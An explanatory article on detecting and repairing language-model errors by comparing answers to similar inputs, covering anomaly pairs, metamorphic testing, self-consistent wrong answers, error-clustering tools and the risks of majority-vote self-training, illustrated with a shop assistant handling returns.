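Suppose the shop sells a video game with an age limit of 18, and five customers ask whether they can buy it. Their messages are identical except for their ages, which are 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19. A perfect assistant tells the first three no and the other two yes, so the messages from the 17-year-old and the 18-year-old form an anomaly pair.

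The same thing happens with any chain of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₖ in which each is similar to the next. If the model gives different answers to x₁ and xₖ, its answer has to change between two neighbours somewhere along the chain. The model can avoid this only by giving every input on the chain the same answer, which would be wrong for some of them.

This happens because A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. But if A and B have the same correct answer, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. When the question has a cut-off, no similarity threshold can guarantee that similar inputs have the same correct answer.

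Some inputs near a cut-off have no clear answer. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) generated images that small classifiers could barely assign to one of two labels. In their main example, the labels were 1 and 7, and the images lacked part of the upper stroke of the 7. Earlier work had found that some borderline images are hard for people too. A group of such images could have high divergence without any definite errors.

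### Differences that should change the answer

One extra detail can reverse the right answer. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant receives "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" and "I'm on warfarin, can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant may be right to say yes to the first customer and no to the second, even though the pair has the highest possible disagreement. If it said yes to both, the pair would have no disagreement, but the second customer could be harmed.

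*FormInv* (2026) uses pairs like this in mathematics. For each of 50 theorems, it includes a false version that differs by one subtle edit, such as a missing condition or an off-by-one boundary, so a good model has to change its answer.

Two different answers to an ambiguous question can both be right. If a shop's customers ask "How long do I have?", its assistant may tell one about the 30-day returns period and another about the two-year warranty. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) has a separate category for this. In its test, a model writes a question for a given answer, then answers its own question. If the question is valid and the new answer is correct but different from the given one, the question was ambiguous. The shop might still want to fix its assistant's behavior, because the assistant should probably have asked what the customers meant.

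Creative requests have practically unlimited acceptable answers. Ten customers who ask for a birthday message should get different ones, so the minimum number of errors in the group is zero. If a customer asked for at most 20 words, the operator can check each output for that requirement without a group.

Finally, the inputs may differ in something outside the message. Suppose the shop changes its policy so that only members can return opened headphones. Two customers send the same message, "Can I return opened headphones?", and one gets a yes and the other a no. Both answers may be right, because the assistant also received each customer's account details. Grouping by message text ignores these details and everything else the model received, such as instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and the date. The first premise holds only if the "input" includes all of it.

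In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often apparent conflicts are real errors. They altered texts in 36 ways, such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms, and specified how each change should affect the output. In most cases, the output should have stayed the same. Three models, including GPT-4, violated these expectations in 18% of about 561,000 tests. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of these violations by hand, and 62% were real errors.

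False alarms occurred most often because an alteration changed the text too much or too little. In other cases, the program flagged two outputs that agreed or were both correct. For example, "singer" and "author" both correctly describe David Bowie's relationship to "Space Oddity". According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the task and the alteration.

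The 62% gives some support to Yang and colleagues' claim that such anomalies "often" signal robustness issues. But Cho and colleagues sampled equally from every combination of model, task and alteration, so 62% isn't the rate among all the conflicts they found. The rate is probably lower in a log, where nobody designed the messages to have the same answer.

### Finding the cause with what-if analysis

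If the assistant says yes to "Can I return headphones I've opened?" and no to "headphones open, return possible?", the analyst can investigate in four steps.

1. Rerun both messages, for example ten times each. If both get a mixture of yeses and noes, sampling noise could explain the conflict.
2. Swap one feature at a time. The analyst turns the fragment into the full sentence in stages, changing the punctuation, then the word order, then "open" to "opened", and runs each version several times. The answer is no at one end and yes at the other, so it has to change at some stage.
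3. Restore the hidden context. If the conflict disappears in the reruns, the cause may be something they left out, such as the account details. The analyst adds these back and then exchanges them, so that each message runs with the other customer's account.
4. Test the suspected cause on fresh inputs.

The order of the swaps can affect which one changes the answer. If the assistant refuses only messages that lack both a verb and a capital letter, adding either one will change the answer, and the analyst will blame whichever was added first. With four features there are only 16 combinations, so the analyst can test them all.

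The analyst needs new inputs because they chose the suspected feature for its effect on this pair. Suppose the analyst writes 20 new questions about returns, each as a full sentence and as a fragment. Ten of the 20 pairs get conflicting answers, and in nine of these the assistant refuses the fragment. If the form made no difference, each conflict would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least nine of the ten going against the fragment would then be 11/1,024, or about 1%.

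| What the analyst finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| Both messages get mixed answers when rerun | some answers are wrong, but possibly by chance |
| The answer depends on the account, and the terms differ | both answers may be right |
| The answer depends on a word that changes the question | the group was too broad |
| The answer depends on wording that shouldn't matter | a robustness failure |

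### A camera pointed at a still scene

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) traced a conflict in a similar way. They had noticed that object detectors counted different numbers of people and cars in video frames that looked the same. The detectors always give the same output for the same frame, so sampling noise couldn't be the cause.

They pointed a camera at a scene of model people and cars. Nothing moved, so the correct count was the same in every frame and any change in the count of correctly detected objects had to involve an error. They measured the change between consecutive frames as

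|c(i) − c(i + 1)| / number of objects in the scene

where c(i) is the number of objects that the detector correctly found in frame i. They then removed the possible causes one by one.

| Causes removed | Largest change between consecutive frames | Largest range within ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| motion | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| motion and video compression | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| motion, compression and flickering light | 8.7% | 13.0% |

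The changes between consecutive frames would fit a scene of 23 objects. The largest change fell from four objects to three and then to two. Some fluctuation remained even with all three causes removed, and it also occurred with two other cameras.

Paul and colleagues suspected the camera's automatic settings. A video camera keeps adjusting its exposure time and signal amplification to make the video look smooth. They couldn't see these values or hold them constant, but they could set a maximum exposure time. Lowering that maximum from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second reduced the largest change from 13.0% to 8.7%.

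This supports Paul and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. A shorter exposure can also affect an image's brightness and noise, and it didn't eliminate the fluctuation. Their significance tests compared the average number of detected objects under different conditions, not the size of the fluctuations. They describe the exposure test as a partial validation. Recording the exact exposure of every frame would allow a stronger test.

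### Wrong answers that agree

If all six customers get the same wrong answer about opened headphones, the group has zero divergence, so it goes to the bottom of the list. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning. Mehta's agents were also wrong on 13% to 18% of the tasks they handled consistently.

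Such errors can make up a large share of the total. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from four sets of financial exams and reports. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it or reordering the options, with three variants of each. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

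| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so they are a good place for an analyst to start. But 60% of all wrong answers were in the consistent category, because it was much larger. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. These cases make up about 47% of all errors, and none would have produced any divergence.

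Comparing the answers with another model's would help only partly. The two models were both consistently wrong on the same items about 3.5 times as often as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models failed independently.

The older models in Cho and colleagues' tests showed the same pattern. When the answer to the original text didn't match the dataset's label, the expected relation still held about 73% of the time. Some of these answers were probably correct, especially in a task where several labels could apply, but the relation also held more than 70% of the time in each of the other three tasks.

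A robustness failure can also produce the same wrong output across a whole group of similar inputs. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics questions with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy from 62% to 49%. Its effect on how often a model repeated the same answer depended on the type of model, and in some cases it could make a wrong answer more repeatable. Comparing outputs within a group can reveal the effect of an irrelevant detail only if the detail varies within that group. Suppose the shop adds an irrelevant notice about a sale to every customer's message, and the notice causes the assistant to refuse all returns. This is a robustness failure, but the log contains no conflict because every message includes the notice.

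### Finding groups from known errors

If the operator knows which answers are wrong, it can look for groups with many errors whether or not the answers agree, as VibE and VISLIX do with images. An early method, the Spotlight, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searches a model's internal representations for regions of high error. It gives each input a weight

k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0)

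where x is the input's representation, μ is the centre of the spotlight, and τ controls its width. An algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss (the penalty for wrong outputs), while the total weight must stay above a minimum. Without the minimum, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst input.

On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish. The model had learned from English text and classified Spanish reviews as negative regardless of their content. Looking for different outputs on similar inputs would have missed this failure, because the model gave these reviews the same answer. By contrast, the individual reviews with the highest loss were mostly mislabeled in the dataset. Each spotlight had a minimum weight of 5% of the dataset, or 1,000 of the 20,000 reviews, so this setting would not find a group of six reviews.

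Newer methods use language models to describe what the errors have in common. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) have a language model compare each wrong answer with the reference answer and, where possible, with other models' correct answers. It gives the first major mistake a short label, and a language model then sorts the labels into categories. For about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets, this produced 17 categories that covered 95.2% of the errors. One of the most common categories was leaving out a required element.

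A judge model preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, because most random alternatives would be clearly wrong. The categories could still help the shop. For example, wrong answers about headphones, vouchers and deliveries might all omit a condition in the shop's rules, and grouping by topic would not reveal this shared error.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, also generate new questions with answers that a program can verify. Their system, ProbeLLM, can explore new topics or write variations on an earlier question. It chooses which earlier question to build on by the score

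E/N + β · √(log M / N)

N is the number of times the system has built on the question, E is how many of the resulting questions the model got wrong, and M is the number of attempts on the branch above it. The constant β controls how much the system favours less-explored questions. Suppose M is 20 and β is 0.5. A question with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.87, while one with one failure in two attempts scores 1.11. The system chooses the question with two attempts first, although its failure rate is lower, because two attempts provide little information.

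ProbeLLM then groups the failures by embeddings that combine the question with a description of the error. It also pairs each failure at the edge of a group with the most similar question the model answered correctly. These pairs resemble anomaly pairs, except that ProbeLLM has already identified the wrong answer, and the two questions may have different correct answers. ProbeLLM found 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with two and four from existing benchmarks. For the five models with published noise rates, 32% to 51% of failures did not fit any group.

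All three methods need correct answers, which the shop doesn't have for its log. But a group with uniform answers is quick to check, because if the messages really mean the same thing, someone who knows the returns rule can read one answer and judge them all. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field, to estimate how many errors it would miss.

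### Failures with nothing to compare

A message with no similar neighbour can't form a conflicting pair, so the method misses any wrong answer to it. Such messages may be common. In Cheema and colleagues' search of WildChat, 60% of the messages had no neighbour with a similarity above 0.8. Similarly, Clio can't reliably show rare cases.

A few neighbours may not be enough either. If the assistant gives a wrong answer to a share e of the ways of asking a question, independently, the chance that n messages include both a right and a wrong answer is

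1 − eⁿ − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 10%, the chance is 0 for one message, 18% for two, 47% for six and 88% for 20. The operator can collect a longer log, or write variations of isolated messages and run the model on them. The second option uses altered inputs again, but each one starts from something a customer asked.

### Repairing a confirmed failure

A failing test in ordinary software usually points to a place in the code, but a conflict between a language model's answers doesn't, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains. The cause may lie in the model's billions of parameters, though the operator may still be able to change the instructions or filter the outputs.

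The shop should first save the conflicting messages as tests, with the correct answer from its returns policy. It can then rerun them after every change to the model or its instructions. The simplest repair is probably to state the rule for opened headphones in the assistant's instructions. To check whether the repair works more widely, the shop can test it on new wordings that nobody used while writing the instructions.

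An operator who can train the model can add correctly labelled examples of the failure to the training data. Paul and colleagues retrained the last part of their detector on 34,000 video frames from different places, times of day and weather conditions. On a street video, the largest change between consecutive frames fell from 42.1% to 32.5%, and the detector found more objects. A tracking program's count of separate objects fell from 157 to 94. The true number was 29, so retraining removed about half of the excess.

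Training a model on more failures doesn't always help. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures found by ProbeLLM, results on similar questions improved up to about 150 to 200 examples and then fell slightly, possibly because the examples were too narrow. Results on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

### Training for agreement

Training the model to agree with its own most common answer doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can make the model wrong more often. If the 60 noes in the voucher group are right, successful training would raise the number of wrong answers from 340 to 400 and reduce the divergence to zero.

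Researchers have studied this risk in majority-vote training, which samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that the model converges on whichever answer was most probable at the start, right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common, and so more likely to win the next vote.

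When two answers start almost level, chance can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the probability that the runner-up wins. In their simplest case, where training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others, it is approximately

P(Y > β/σ)

Y is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution, β is the initial gap between the two answers, and σ measures the noise in the early votes on the same scale. If the gap is half of σ, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. In experiments with three language models, Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. When they kept training on some of the questions, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided ones.

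In the worst cases, a model learns to agree with itself without solving the problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that after long training for self-agreement, a model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a model that kept inserting the same wrong answer.

However, majority-vote training often works well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared it with training on correct answers to mathematics problems. In five models, the two methods changed the parameters in the same average direction, within the margin of error. Each update combines many problems, and the effects of wrong votes mostly cancelled out. Even for 76 problems where the majority was wrong, the combined update favoured correct answers in 82% of cases. Training on correct answers still gave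 better final results.

The errors cancel out only if they are unrelated. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random didn't change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a common rule did. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect majority-vote training to fail when many problems share the same error. A training set made from a few groups of similar messages probably contains such shared errors, because hundreds of customers may have received the same wrong answer for the same reason.

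Even with correct labels, training a model to ignore irrelevant changes can teach it to ignore relevant ones too. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) examined models that had learned to ignore extra pieces attached to a network of points. None of the pieces in training affected the correct answer, so a model could succeed by giving less weight to all attached pieces, including ones that did matter. Changing the original network instead of attaching a piece didn't always expose the problem. The paper recommends testing with the same kind of change as in training, but in cases where it changes the correct answer. If the shop trains its assistant to treat "headphones open, return possible?" like a full sentence, it should also test fragments with a different correct answer, such as "software downloaded, return possible?"
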